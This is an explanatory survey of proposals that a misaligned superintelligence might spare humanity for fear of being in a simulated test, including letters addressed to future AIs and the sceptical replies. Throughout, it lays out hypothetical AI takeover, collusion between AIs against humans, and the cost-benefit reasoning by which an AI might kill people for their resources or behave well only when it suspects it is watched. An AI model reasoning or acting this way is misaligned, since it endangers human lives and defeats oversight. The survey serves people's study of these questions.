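Even if the tests happen, an AI might not respond to them. It could destroy the world before it thought about simulations. It could also have a fixed assumption that its world is real, either because its programmers built that in or because an evolutionary process favoured AIs that acted as if it were true. Michael Vassar, in a comment on Nelson's first list, suggested that the AI might know of another type of simulation that it is more likely to be in. Matolcsi lists a similar possibility, but doubts that many other hypotheses about the simulators would be as probable as the hypothesis that they are a successful humanity.

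An AI might also want something that decent simulators could not give it. Matolcsi would then try to negotiate a substitute. If an AI loved hunting foxes, for example, he might offer it 30 planets stocked with robot foxes that feel nothing, instead of 10 with real foxes.

His list also includes the possibility that many people could die even if the AI accepts the deal. An AI competing with rivals to take over the world might find that using weapons of mass destruction was the quickest way to win. The deaths would reduce its ten-planet reward, but that loss would hardly matter compared with the chance of controlling the universe if its world were real. The scheme might then prevent human extinction but still leave billions of people dead.

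### Letters to a future AI

Supporters publish these plans because a future AI may read them. Matolcsi says this was his main reason for writing. He can't reward an AI that has taken over his world. But an AI that finds his post learns that some people in a civilisation unsure of its survival wanted to run these tests. Similar people probably existed in the civilisations that survived, so the post is some evidence that there are simulators who would reward it. The AI can also learn from the post what those simulators might want it to do.

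Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* is a letter to a "Young AI", one that has begun to improve itself but is not yet superintelligent. It offers around 40 arguments for preserving humanity, and Turchin estimates that publishing it raises our chance of survival by something like 1%. To avoid Nelson's reliance on a friendly AI, Turchin argues that the AI may be inside many nested simulations, with an unknown number of levels, and that any of the simulators above it could be testing whether it is benevolent.

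Turchin asks the AI to let humans survive and also to spend about a millionth of its resources behaving as a benevolent AI would. For an AI that controlled a whole galaxy, that would be the energy of 100,000 stars.

The letter *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* (Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2023) combines the argument about testing with a more mundane one. If humans survive and keep playing video games about important periods of history, they may simulate the arrival of superintelligence countless times for fun. The letter's existence isn't evidence that the AI's world is real, since a faithful simulation of history would include the letter too. Miller and colleagues personally commit to treating kindly any superintelligence that respects humanity, if it turns out to be in a simulation they can influence, but they admit they can't guarantee that this will become a general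 practice. Their promise is much vaguer than Matolcsi's terms, and an AI would struggle to work out what it was worth.

Some readers of the letter doubted it could have any effect, because a superintelligence would already know every argument in it. One reader replied that it might make a slight difference as training data, by influencing an AI before its goals were settled. Miller and colleagues encourage people to share copies of the letter for this reason. Another reader worried that telling an AI it may be in a simulation could do harm by encouraging deception.

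Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and extended the promise of kind treatment to any AI that the authors believe deserves moral consideration, whether in a simulation or in our own world. Chakrabarti also concedes the exercise is probably "quixotic".

### AIs that align themselves

A more recent argument does not rely on promises or rewards. In *Why ASIs Might Self-Align*, Chowdhury (2025) argues that a superintelligence would cooperate with humans simply because it could not rule out being in a test. A shorter version, *A Neglected Alignment Strategy*, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026.

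Chowdhury reasons that any civilisation able to deploy a superintelligence would first run extensive simulations to see how it behaved. An AI that defected in a simulation could expect its simulators to delete it, much as developers discard failed training runs. In base reality, defecting would bring it into conflict with humans. Cooperation therefore seems better in both cases, so the AI doesn't need to estimate how likely it is to be in a simulation.

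This works only if defection is also a bad idea in base reality. That may be true for an AI that humans can still fight, but the paperclip maker described earlier has already won, and in base reality it would lose little by taking the humans' metal. Such an AI would gain something by defecting if its world is real and lose something if it isn't, so it still has to weigh the odds that it is in a simulation, as it does in Matolcsi's scheme.

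Chowdhury also considers a world with several superintelligences that might conspire against humans. Each has to worry that one of the others is a spy working for the simulators. If an AI needs 20 partners, and each independently has a 5% chance of being a spy, the chance that at least one is a spy is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. Adding partners makes the conspiracy riskier, though an AI strong enough to act alone would not have this problem.

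Chowdhury makes some predictions that could prove the argument wrong if they fail. One is that by 2027, leading models will flag more than 15% of their own high-stakes outputs as potentially misaligned when nobody is supervising them. Another is that more capable AIs will defect less often in experiments with several agents. Chowdhury would give up the central claim if models became more deceptive and more resistant to shutdown as they grew more capable, without also reporting more of their own faults.

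The essay acknowledges that cooperation might not last. An AI that found no sign of a simulation after centuries of searching might decide that its world was real and turn on the humans. Matolcsi's requirement that the AI bind itself early is meant to prevent this. Chowdhury suggests instead that the AI may never be able to verify that its world is real. In an addendum from January 2026, Chowdhury calls a different problem the weakest link: the simulators might be selecting for raw capability and have no interest in cooperation.

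Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes giving AIs a worldview called "Simulation Theology" rather than waiting for them to reach such conclusions themselves. In this worldview, our universe is a simulation that exists to train humans for distant missions in base reality. An AI that harmed humanity would defeat that purpose, and whoever ran the simulation would probably shut it down, along with the AI. Habdank models the proposal on research suggesting that people with psychopathic traits behave better if they believe a god is always watching them.

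Habdank hypothesizes that holding the worldview would make AIs less deceptive, but doesn't claim that the worldview is true. Humanity's central role in it comes from an analogy with engineers who train robots in simulated worlds. A superintelligence could examine that analogy, and it might stop believing the worldview if it thought of a more likely reason for someone to simulate it.

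## The case that simulators would have no reason to care about the humans

Every proposal to reward AIs for sparing their creators depends on what the AI expects its simulators to want. A paperclip-making AI would have to think that simulators who would reward it for mercy are more likely than simulators who would reward it for killing. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that it would have no reason to think so, and that people who expect otherwise are thinking wishfully.

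In 2022 Soares accepted that some copies of our world probably exist inside simulations. But he thought the simulators could just as well reward the AI for achieving its own goals very well, or for filling the universe with molecule-sized corkscrews, as for being nice to humans. He used the corkscrew example, which he didn't mean the AI to take seriously, to show that people hope for friendly simulators because they want things to turn out well, not because they have evidence about who the simulators are.

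Yudkowsky and Soares repeat the argument in a footnote to *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book on superintelligence. They accept that a superintelligence might wonder about simulators, but think it would have to weigh any chance that they want it to be nice against equally remote possibilities, such as an alien who would be very upset if it *didn't* kill the humans. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. A standard objection to the wager is that some other god might punish the believer.

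Soares also has a version of the argument that doesn't need hostile simulators. Simulators could care about a great many things, so whatever they are willing to offer is spread thinly. He asks why they would reward an AI for keeping humans alive and not for building giant gold obelisks. Simulators who want obelisks may have nothing against humans, but they could still offer the AI more for the same star system.

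### When the hypotheses cancel

Suppose the paperclip maker assigns a 10% probability to its simulators rewarding it for something, and divides that 10% among four types of simulator. The figures are invented.

| What the simulators want | The AI's credence | What they reward |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that treats its creators well | 3% | Sparing the humans |
| An AI that is skilled at pursuing its own goal | 2% | Making as many paperclips as possible |
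| Something unrelated, such as corkscrews | 4% | Making corkscrews, whatever happens to the humans |
| Harm to the humans | 1% | Killing the humans |

The other 90% covers base reality and simulators who reward nothing. Suppose also that all the rewards are equally large, that the AI forfeits the reward for skill if it leaves the humans any metal, and that it can make corkscrews whether or not they are alive. Sparing the humans and killing them then each give the AI a 3% chance of a reward it would otherwise lose. These chances cancel out, so the AI takes the metal, which it wants anyway.

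More generally, let $k$ be the AI's credence in simulators who reward sparing the humans, and $h$ its credence in simulators who reward conduct that kills them. If the reward is worth $R$ and sparing the humans costs $c$, the AI should spare them when

$$k - h > \frac{c}{R}$$

The size of the asymmetry it needs therefore depends on the exchange rate. Matolcsi offers ten planets for one, so $k$ would have to exceed $h$ by about ten percentage points. In the table, the credence in the first row would have to rise from 3% to more than 13%.

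Under the assumptions of *Alignment by default*, a far smaller asymmetry can be enough, because the AI stands to lose everything and would give up only 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's energy by sparing the humans. Raising the first row from 3% to 3.0001% would then give the AI more than 2,000 times the asymmetry it needs. But the same tiny change in the last row would give the AI a reason to kill the humans even if it had no use for their metal.

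Sceptics also dispute the claim that an AI would lose little by sparing humans. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the resources humans control would be very useful to an AI at the start of its expansion, when it has little else. Commenters on *Alignment by default* added that the survivors might fight back or build a rival AI, and that a slower expansion leaves more time for aliens or a nearby supernova to destroy the AI. The post's author replied that the AI could spare people and still forbid them to build another AI, while giving up almost nothing. This is plausible if the AI already has complete control of the planet, but much less so if it is still fighting for control.

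### Killing as a side effect

The longest argument in the *Alignment by default* exchange is about whether any simulator would reward eradicating the humans. One commenter proposed several rival tests, including one of how well the AI designs a shell of solar collectors around the sun. An AI that passed this test would kill the humans in the process.

The author answered with a list of tests that don't require killing anyone, such as whether the AI can trade with its creators or do nothing. The commenter replied that many such tests wouldn't protect the humans, because an AI could trade with them first and kill them afterwards. Human survival is a specific outcome that most goals don't include.

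The author then revised the argument to say that simulators who want a good solar shell don't want the humans dead. The deaths are a by-product that the AI can avoid by giving up a tiny part of its output, and hardly anyone would run a simulation just to reward extermination. This reply removes much of the symmetry. If the simulators in the second row reward an AI in proportion to the number of paperclips it makes, one that lets sunlight reach the Earth loses less than a billionth of the reward. Their 2% then barely affects the decision, leaving 3% in favour of mercy and 1% against.

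The commenter's examples suggest two ways to restore the tie. In one, the simulators are testing AIs for a video game and will release only the best performer. A billionth of the output could decide a close contest, so the AI couldn't treat losing it as trivial. In the other, a more powerful AI is running simulations to find the best way to get rid of humanity, and will carry out the winning plan. A simulator could therefore have a coherent reason to reward eradication. But an AI that still needs such a plan hasn't taken over its own world yet, so it probably lacks the resources to run many detailed simulations. Once it has taken over, it needs the plan only if it expects to meet other species like us.

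### Reputation among powerful minds

An AI might also spare its creators to avoid looking like a traitor. A commenter on *Alignment by default* suggested that alien superintelligences might attack on sight any AI that had wiped out the species that built it. Simulators deciding whether to let an AI into their own world could also worry that it would betray them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject this in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, another page of their supplement. People who see a man take eggs from a hen in his barn don't conclude that he is a thief, and AIs could likewise respect one another's property and ignore ours without inconsistency. They may be able to inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves so that others can verify their honesty, or jointly build a third AI that represents them both. They would then have little need to judge one another by how they had treated humans.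 Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs like these to deal with one another for "verifiable benefit", not for honour. Humans can't take part in these deals because we couldn't tell an honest proposal from a swindle.

Soares (2022) explains the game theory behind this using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Two agents who can predict each other's choices may both cooperate, because each can see that if it betrays the other, the other will betray it. But if one player is a rock with "cooperate" written on it, the rock cooperates no matter what, so an agent that wants paperclips betrays it. Soares thinks that humans who release an AI they don't understand are like the rock, because their decision to release it doesn't depend on what it will do to them later.

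He allows for an exception. If 10% of the players an agent might face are rocks, and the other 90% cooperate only with agents that would cooperate with a rock, then the agent should be good to rocks. Soares is fairly sure that players like the 90% don't own most of the wealth in reality, but this is a judgement about who exists and doesn't follow from the theory. Simulators who watched how an AI treated its creators before dealing with it would be like the 90%.

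*The case for AI property rights* offers another reply. It argues that secure property is a focal point, which holds because everyone expects others to respect it. Taking people's property would weaken the arrangement that protects the AIs from one another, even when human labour is worthless and people live entirely off what they own. This might restrain several AIs that share a world and can't fully read each other's minds. It is much less likely to restrain a paperclip maker that has no equals, and simulators don't need a convention to protect them from a program they can switch off.

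### Simulators descended from humans

Matolcsi replies to Soares that the AI can do better than treat every imaginable simulator alike. It would ask who might want to simulate the Earth just as an AI takes over, and the descendants of Earth's own civilisation are an obvious answer. They might be humans with an aligned superintelligence, or misaligned AIs that had replaced the humans. Matolcsi thinks the humans would have at least as good a reason to simulate this period as the AIs would. If descendants are running the simulation, the chance that they are friendly to humans should then be at least as high as the chance that humanity kept control. For example, if humanity keeps control one time in five, the AI should put at least a 20% chance on its simulators being friendly, given that they are descendants.

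The other 80% might have different interests. *Our Reality* proposes that a paperclip maximizer is simulating us to learn what sort of superintelligence evolved species tend to build, so that it knows what rivals to expect as it spreads through space. Such a simulator would have no obvious reason to reward kindness.

Simulators like this weaken Matolcsi's argument but don't cancel it. An observer who pays for nothing is neutral between mercy and killing, so a large number of observers lowers $k$ without raising $h$. To restore the tie, the sceptic needs misaligned descendants who reward ruthlessness. Some might, if they were looking for an AI to use as a weapon, but this takes a more particular story than mere curiosity does. (How common each type of simulator would be is a separate question.)

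Friendly descendants wouldn't necessarily reward the AI either. The sceptical commenter on *Alignment by default* guessed that humans might make most of their detailed simulations for entertainment. The post's author doubted this, and argued that simulations become less useful the more they differ from reality. If so, the AI should be able to learn something about the people running a simulation from the humans in it. The commenter answered that even if simulated humans want to live, the AI can't infer from this what the simulators want, since another AI could have made the simulation.

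The author objected that, by this reasoning, learning that God had created us would tell us nothing about the purpose of life. The commenter replied that knowing who one's creator is differs from suspecting that one has an unknown creator, and that an AI that merely suspects it is in a simulation becomes less sure who made it. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't show that the AI would know nothing about its simulators. Anyone who simulates the Earth has chosen it over all the other worlds they could have simulated, and people with ancestors here have an unusually good reason to choose it.

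### Tests of how the strong treat the weak

Simulators might care about an AI's treatment of humans without being human or descended from humans. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) proposes that a successful civilisation create worlds in which an agent wrongly believes it is supreme, and watch how it treats weaker agents. If it leaves them some resources, the simulators reveal themselves and give it more resources in their own world. If it is cruel, they give it less, but they don't punish it harshly, because they might be in such a test themselves.

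These simulators would also edit how the agent reasons about mathematics and logic. They couldn't make 2 + 2 equal 5, but they could stop the agent from having thoughts that would expose the deception. In one example, a group of old women have mastered magic and rule their world, and whenever they reason about magic from first principles, the edits convince them that it is mathematically certain to exist. The idea is meant to influence an AI that has calculated that beings like its creators never win anywhere, because it would have to consider that its simulators might have tampered with the calculation.

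The proposal calls for very little in return. The hope is that the AI will set aside 0.0000001% of its universe for weaker agents, which would be ten trillion stars if it can reach $10^{22}$.

One commenter saw no reason why a powerful civilisation with no alignment problem of its own would run these tests. The author replied that in any conflict, a side that fears losing completely could have a motive, because it would want the winner to wonder whether it was in a test. The author also thinks humans value "divine justice" for its own sake. Both motives are possible, but neither is much about finding a trustworthy partner. Simulators who did want one would learn little from an AI that was kind only because it suspected a test, and they might prefer to watch AIs that had never considered the possibility.

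Matolcsi, commenting on the post, asked how the AI would know whom to protect. The simulators might be crystal people who want it to leave rocks unbroken, or they might care about octopuses or beings that don't exist yet. The author answered that the AI should be kind to all weaker agents, since the universe has room for them, and that few simulators would want the weak to suffer, because evolution tends to produce similar values in different species. Matolcsi replied that the universe runs out of room if "agents" covers enough things, and that beings from a world with a different logic may not have evolved at all. He also argued that if an AI can't trust its own logic, it can't trust the reasoning that led it to be kind. He would start with simulators whose history resembles ours, and he saw a decent chance that trade with more exotic simulators wouldn't work.

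### Fellow feeling among evolved species

Evolved species may have some sympathy for other evolved species, particularly if they remember nearly losing control of their own AIs. One of Matolcsi's readers expected that they would often give up a moderate amount of resources to save aliens from extermination. Soares doubted that they would devote much to doomed species in general when they could help species that resembled them.

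Soares allows that aliens might still be kind to us. He thinks an AI that killed us might first scan our brains, in case it later met aliens willing to buy the scans. Compassionate aliens might then give us somewhere small to live. He finds this hope more straightforward than payments from distant simulators, because the buyers could trade with the AI directly. Both hopes require the aliens to be nice, and he warns that they may not be.

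Simulators' sympathy for other species could be narrow. When a reader asked Matolcsi whether humans should treat animals well in case the animals had simulators of their own, he said he didn't expect many people to simulate worlds where crows build an industrial civilisation and then reward the crows for being kind to baboons. Humans care about some animals, but few would think of running that test. If other evolved species are equally uninterested in us, their sympathy adds little to the case for mercy beyond what our own descendants might contribute.

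### Could the AI know what the simulators want?

Even simulators who care about humans can't influence the AI unless it can work out what they would reward. Soares imagines humans who offer to release a paperclip maker if it will later turn half the universe into diamonds. When they define a diamond as carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern, the AI replies that this leaves far too much unspecified, and that if it has to guess, the result may be worth almost nothing to them. "Do what is good" would be harder still to specify. If humans have trained the AI on examples they labelled good and bad, it may notice that they labelled some bad things good by mistake, and conclude that "good" means whatever humans would label good. Soares argues that people who could specify what they wanted, and confirm that the AI would deliver it, would already have solved most of alignment and could build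 a friendly AI instead of bargaining.

Matolcsi answers that guessing what simulators want is an ordinary prediction problem, like those the AI faced in training. He also asks the AI only to leave people alive and free, which he thinks is far easier to understand than the best possible future.

Soares and Matolcsi disagree less than they appear to, because Soares's objection applies to people who have to judge an AI before they release it. Matolcsi's simulators have a superintelligence to judge the AI, so it doesn't matter to them that the AI's creators couldn't have checked it.

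The AI still has to make the prediction, and its training doesn't fully prepare it. In training, it got feedback from the people whose approval it was predicting, but it has never had any from its simulators. It can predict what descendants of humans would want only if it has already concluded that descendants of humans are watching. Matolcsi acknowledges that his question about the crystal people therefore applies to his own scheme too. It is less serious there because he starts with simulators who resemble us.

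A wrong guess about what simulators want would also do the most harm in base reality, where nobody could correct it. An AI might kill everyone because it decided that its simulators would be satisfied with stored scans of human brains. If they weren't, they could give it a smaller reward and restore the people, but only if it was in a simulation.

### What the suffering in the world suggests

The AI also has evidence about its simulators from the world they made, which contains famine, torture and disease. If the simulators cared about humans, the AI might expect them to have prevented some of this, or not to have run the simulation at all.

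This evidence could matter a lot. Suppose the simulators in the first row of the table would be only a tenth as likely as the others to run a world with so much suffering. Their weight falls from 3 to 0.3, while the weight of the simulators who want harm stays at 1. The balance then favours killing the humans, even if the simulators who value skill give no extra reward for it.

Friendly simulators might still run a world that looks like this one, because a test of a young AI has to resemble a real history, and real histories are full of suffering. Caring simulators could run such a history by using actors, as Matolcsi suggests, or by providing the afterlife he promises. *Karma Tests* proposes replacing anyone an agent decides to torture with an actor and moving the intended victim out of the simulation. The AI couldn't detect any of this from inside, so the suffering it observes is weaker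 evidence of the simulators' indifference than it seems.

The simulators also don't have to care about the humans in the simulation. Matolcsi's scheme is meant mainly to protect humans in base reality, so simulators with that purpose could be callous towards simulated people and still reward the AI for sparing them. But they would need to care enough about strangers in other worlds to keep spending resources on the tests after their own world was safe.

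## Who would run simulations of AI being created, and why

What simulators would reward depends largely on why they are running the simulation. Someone who simulates the creation of AI to learn about possible enemies may not care what happens to the humans, and may stop the simulation before the AI has decided what to do with them. The likely motives differ in who would have them, how detailed the simulation must be and how long it must run.

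### Learning about rivals

*Our Reality*, an essay by James Miller and Alexey Turchin, describes a paperclip maximizer that simulates us to find out what rivals it may meet in space. Miller and Turchin think this knowledge would help it decide how much to devote to its military and let it trade where possible. It would simulate species like ours, rather than the superintelligences they build, partly because evolved minds vary less and are easier to sample. Simulating a finished superintelligence could also be dangerous, because the simulated one might find a way to influence the world outside, and similar superintelligences might regard the simulation as a hostile act.

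Such a simulation would centre on the arrival of AI. The simulators would need good models of the people and events that shape the AI, but they could fake most of history and most of the sky, and many of the apparent people might have no conscious experiences. Miller and Turchin predict that the simulation will end or reset once humans lose control to an AI or make sure they will never build one.

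In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks* (2019), Turchin, Batin and colleagues describe a similar project, which they call a "Fermi simulation" after the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. An alien AI might simulate many possible civilisations to estimate how many survive and what they build. Simulating the roughly 150 years from the early twentieth century to the arrival of AI would cover most of the critical choices.

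Simulators might not need detailed simulations. One reader of *Our Reality* pointed out that engineers don't simulate aeroplanes molecule by molecule, and that a simplified model might predict roughly what kind of AI humans would build without containing any conscious beings. Miller and Turchin include this among the reasons they may be wrong. They add that superintelligences might predict one another from game theory alone, or might live too far apart ever to meet. If simplified models are good enough, few simulations would contain an AI that could wonder whether its world is real.

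### Bargaining

Turchin and colleagues suggest that an AI might also run simulations to find partners for acausal trade, since it can't contact distant AIs and ask what they want. Any AI or civilisation with something to offer could have this motive. The simulation would again centre on AI, but it would need more detail, because the simulators would have to learn how an AI reasons about offers as well as what it values. They would have to run it until the simulated AI had made some decisions.

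The simulators may be bargaining for something unrelated to humans. If they want staples, they will want to know whether a paperclip-making AI keeps its side of a deal about staples. The reward scheme is an exception, because its simulators are bargaining for the lives of the humans in other worlds.

### Testing AIs before use

A developer could test a new AI in a simulated world before releasing it, and a superintelligence could test its own successors the same way. Turchin and colleagues think a self-improving AI will need to check that each new version is safe and stable. The simulation has to seem real to the AI being tested, which may be smarter than anyone else in it. To learn whether the AI would seize power, the testers have to give it a chance to do so.

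Even a misaligned AI running simulations could care how the simulated AIs treat their creators. An AI that plans to hand power to a successor it creates has good reason to reject candidates that turn on their creators. But it could test their loyalty more directly by simulating itself as the creator, so it would need some further reason to simulate humans in that role.

### History and entertainment

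Historians could use simulations to find out what would have happened if things had gone differently. Greene (2018), in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, gives the example of a researcher studying the causes of the First World War. The researcher would have to run a vast number of simulations with slightly different starting conditions and look for trends. The simulated people would need realistic psychology and their world realistic physics, or the researcher would learn nothing about the actual past.

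The obvious candidates to run these simulations are our descendants, human or AI. Many of their simulations would be of ordinary history, such as the events of 1914, and would contain no AI that could be kind or cruel. But a civilisation that had barely survived the arrival of AI might study that period more than any other, and an AI might want to investigate its own origins.

Someone who just wants to experience the First World War needs one simulation, or a few. But Greene thinks entertainment might account for as many simulations as research does, because people use simulations for both today. Turchin and colleagues note that if films and games count as simulations, most of the simulations people create now are for entertainment. A game could be less detailed than a research simulation, since it only has to satisfy its players.

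Miller and Turchin see several signs that our world isn't a game. Its plotlines break off, nobody censors its atrocities, and most people have dull roles, whereas players of historical games usually prefer to be kings. But they say that the heads of AI companies, and leading AI models if those models are conscious, should be much less confident in the essay's thesis. A superintelligence about to take over the world has a role about as exciting as any could be, so the dullness of most human lives gives it little reason to rule out being in a simulation run for entertainment.

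### Would misaligned AIs run most of them?

Miller and Turchin conclude that the simulator of our world is probably a misaligned AI. They reason from four premises:

1. Humans are likely to create a misaligned AI.
2. Humans are fairly typical of species with advanced technology, so such AIs are common.
3. Almost any AI with large ambitions would devote significant resources to working out what other superintelligences it will meet.
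4. We are most likely to be in whichever kind of simulation contains the most observers like us.

They also think this explains several things about our world. A misaligned AI would be indifferent to our suffering. It would have a reason to simulate the years just before superintelligence, which is when we seem to live. It might prefer to simulate reckless species rather than sensible ones, because misaligned AIs vary much more than aligned ones and it would need more runs to sample them.

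Some of this evidence is weak. Miller and Turchin count both the complexity of our world and the simplicity of its physics in favour of their thesis, because an accurate simulation would be complex and simple laws save computing power. They acknowledge that these two points conflict. The third premise also applies to aligned AIs, as one reader objected, since they too would want to know whom they might meet. The motive therefore doesn't show that the simulators are misaligned. Whether they are depends on how often AIs turn out misaligned and how much suffering aligned ones would be willing to simulate.

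Our descendants would have some motives that a misaligned AI lacks. They might simulate the past to bring back the dead, to play in it, or to protect humans in less fortunate worlds. Turchin and colleagues offer rough guesses about how many runs various projects would take:

| Purpose of the simulations | Estimated number of runs |
|---|---|
| Confining the first advanced AI in a virtual world | Ten to thousands |
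| Letting a hostile AI outwit or blackmail its owners | Ten to thousands |
| Working out what humans value, so that an AI can follow it | A few |
| Resurrecting the dead | Possibly one |
| Making hostile AIs doubt that their world is real | Perhaps trillions |

These figures are only guesses, but there is a good reason to expect the last one to be much larger. Simulations run for research bring diminishing returns. A simulator who wants to know what share of species build misaligned AIs can estimate it to within about one percentage point from 10,000 runs, and a hundred times as many runs would make the estimate only ten times as precise. But people who want to make an AI doubt that its world is real benefit from having more simulations. If even a few successful civilisations run simulations for this purpose, theirs could outnumber those of many curious AIs.

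### Counter-simulations

One of Matolcsi's readers objected that a victorious AI could also simulate many young AIs taking over worlds like ours, to increase the number that pursue their goals undisturbed. If AIs win far more often than humans do, they will also have far more resources for running simulations. A young AI might then conclude that its simulators, if it has any, are probably AIs that don't mind what it does to the humans.

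Simulations run by AIs would not by themselves change the decision of an AI with linear values, even if they outnumbered the humans' simulations. In the earlier example, 100 successful civilisations each run 1,000 tests and offer ten planets in each, for a total of a million planets. The other 900 civilisations lose control to AIs, each of which gives up one planet if it spares the humans. If those 900 AIs also run a billion simulations that offer no planets, a young AI that sees no value in simulated metal neither gains nor loses by sparing the humans in them. It still has a million planets to gain in the tests and 900 to lose in base reality.

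To reverse the decision, the victorious AIs would have to reward young AIs for killing, and would need to offer almost a million planets in total, so each victorious AI would give up about 1,110 planets to gain one. Matolcsi makes this point in his reply, where he says that the real burden is rewarding the simulated AIs and that it would be hard to offer more than humanity does. He and others would give much more than one planet to save the Earth, whereas an AI with linear values would refuse such a bad trade. He expects few other AIs to make offers, because they have nothing here that they want to protect.

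The objection is stronger for an AI that mainly wants to survive. Matolcsi concedes that such an AI might decide to conquer the universe, simulate its own youth many times, and give every copy a long life. This could take few resources, since each copy may need no more than a server. He doesn't know how to assess this plan, but thinks leaving the Earth alone would still be worthwhile for the AI, because it would give up very little and improve its chance of survival if its simulators turn out to be human.

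### Reasons to run few simulations or none

Advanced civilisations might refuse to create worlds full of suffering. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* warns that simulations run for research, entertainment or threats could cause harm on a catastrophic scale. But Bostrom argued in 2003 that moral disapproval alone would not make simulations rare. Almost everyone with the means to run them would also have to lose the desire to, or laws would have to reliably stop those who still wanted to. He also doubted that creating a human race is wrong, since we usually regard our own existence as good.

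A partial ban would mostly remove simulations run by kind civilisations. Suppose kind civilisations would run 1,000 simulations of AI's arrival and indifferent ones would run 9,000. If moral scruples prevent 900 of the simulations by kind civilisations, their share falls from 10% to about 1%. Turchin and colleagues describe this effect and infer that our simulators, if we have any, are probably more or less indifferent to suffering. They make an exception for a benevolent AI, which might simulate a painful history if it switched off people's experiences during the worst moments.

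Civilisations might also have better things to do than run these simulations. Even a simulation that needs almost no resources competes with countless other such projects, and there won't be enough resources for all of them. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that any particular simulation would be run. However, a world has only one original history, so even a few simulations of that history would outnumber it.

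The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks the possibility that we are simulated isn't worth taking seriously. His *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy* (2023) responds to a book by the philosopher David Chalmers, who puts the chance at about 25%. Godfrey-Smith wonders why researchers would simulate an entire world when a small region for a short time might do, and he thinks simulating lives like ours for fun would be rather sadistic. The simulation argument is supposed to follow from our own picture of science and of what intelligent agents want, so he thinks it becomes much weaker each time its defenders have to answer "who knows why they'd do it?"

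Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, argues that simulators would have the same motives as people who run simulations now, including science, engineering and prediction. For example, they might simulate universes with different physical laws to learn what kinds of universe are possible. He accepts that ethics, expense or lack of interest could still keep them from running simulations.

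Godfrey-Smith also doubts that a simulated brain would be conscious. He suspects that experience depends partly on large-scale electrical rhythms in the brain, which influence when individual neurons fire. A computer can store numbers that describe these rhythms, but he thinks it would have to physically reproduce something like them to have experiences. If he is right, conscious simulations would require special hardware and be too expensive to run in large numbers.

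Chalmers answers that brains are noisy, so human behaviour can't depend on exact timing. The parts of a computer also do affect one another, and he thinks they could reproduce the pattern of interactions that matters. He argues that even a sceptic should take seriously both that conscious simulations are possible and that unsimulated beings will make many of them. If each claim gets a credence of even 10%, and the two are independent, there is a 1% chance that most humanlike beings are simulated.

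This dispute about consciousness matters less to an AI than to us. If Godfrey-Smith is right, a person who is certain of having experiences has good evidence that they aren't software. A new superintelligence is software whether or not its world is a simulation, and it can't check whether the humans around it are conscious. His doubts about the simulators' motives still apply, although simulators who want to test an AI have an obvious reason to build it a convincing world.

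### The cost of simulating a superintelligence

A world takes much more computing power to simulate as its computers improve. Turchin and colleagues estimate that the bitcoin network alone performed about $10^{23}$ operations per second in 2019, which they say a simulator could not easily approximate. That is about an eighth of the roughly $8 \times 10^{23}$ operations per second performed by all the human brains alive that year, using Bostrom's lowest estimate for a single brain.

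Simulating a superintelligence that covered planets with computers would require vastly more computing power. Simulators studying the arrival of AI would therefore miss the most interesting results if they stopped before the AI started to improve itself, but the computing power they need would grow enormously if they continued for long afterwards. Turchin and colleagues consider computational overload the most likely reason for a simulation to end.

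Miller and Turchin later wrote an open letter, *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, which asks our supposed simulator to keep our world running. They suggest that humans could find the simulator's blind spots or let it practise diplomacy, and they say that continuing the simulation would take negligible extra resources. That may be true for a world of humans, even slightly improved ones, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2019 estimate if the world also contains a growing superintelligence.

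### Greene's termination argument

Preston Greene thinks the greatest danger comes from people in a simulation who start running their own simulations. Ordinary computing, even by an enormous theorem-proving machine, has a limit that simulators can predict in principle. But when people simulate their civilisation's past, the simulated people may do the same, and so on without end. Programmers today usually terminate a program stuck in an endless loop. Simulators could instead alter the world so that its simulation computers fail or its people lose interest in running simulations, but this could ruin an experiment on how such people behave.

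Greene explains the consequences with a story about Margaret, a programmer who can run millions of simulations of her own past. To avoid endlessly nested simulations, her program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run it. She assigns a value of 0 to not running the program, 1 to running it if she is in base reality, and −1 to running it if she is simulated, because she would then be destroyed.

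If Margaret runs the program for reasons that her simulated copies share, they will run it too. With a million copies, her chance of being the original is then about one in a million, so the expected value of running the program is almost exactly −1. An evidential decision theorist would therefore not run it. Causal decision theory gives no stable answer. The more Margaret expects to run the program, the more likely she is to be simulated, so running it looks more dangerous when she expects to run it and safer when she expects to refrain.

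Greene applies this to whole civilisations. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a safety group checked that it could not destroy the Earth. He argues that even a 0.001% risk would have required extraordinary benefits to justify the experiment. Running simulations of our past could carry a larger risk, and if advanced civilisations recognise this, few will run them. We would then have less reason to think we are simulated.

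Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* develops this into a case for Bostrom's second alternative, that almost no posthuman civilisation runs many such simulations. The argument rests on self-preservation, so it applies even to simulators who have no moral objections. A civilisation can't make itself safe by running just one simulation, because the people inside may start others until one of them exhausts the computing power available in base reality. But it can avoid the risk by declining to run simulations, which doesn't require anyone else's cooperation as nuclear disarmament does.

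This reasoning would not stop every simulator. Turchin and colleagues point out that an infinite universe would probably contain some who accept the risk. The argument also assumes that simulators would not want their own world to end. A paperclip maker that cares only about paperclips in base reality would lose none of those if its simulated world ended, although it might lose the chance of a reward. It could therefore run simulations that a cautious human civilisation would not.

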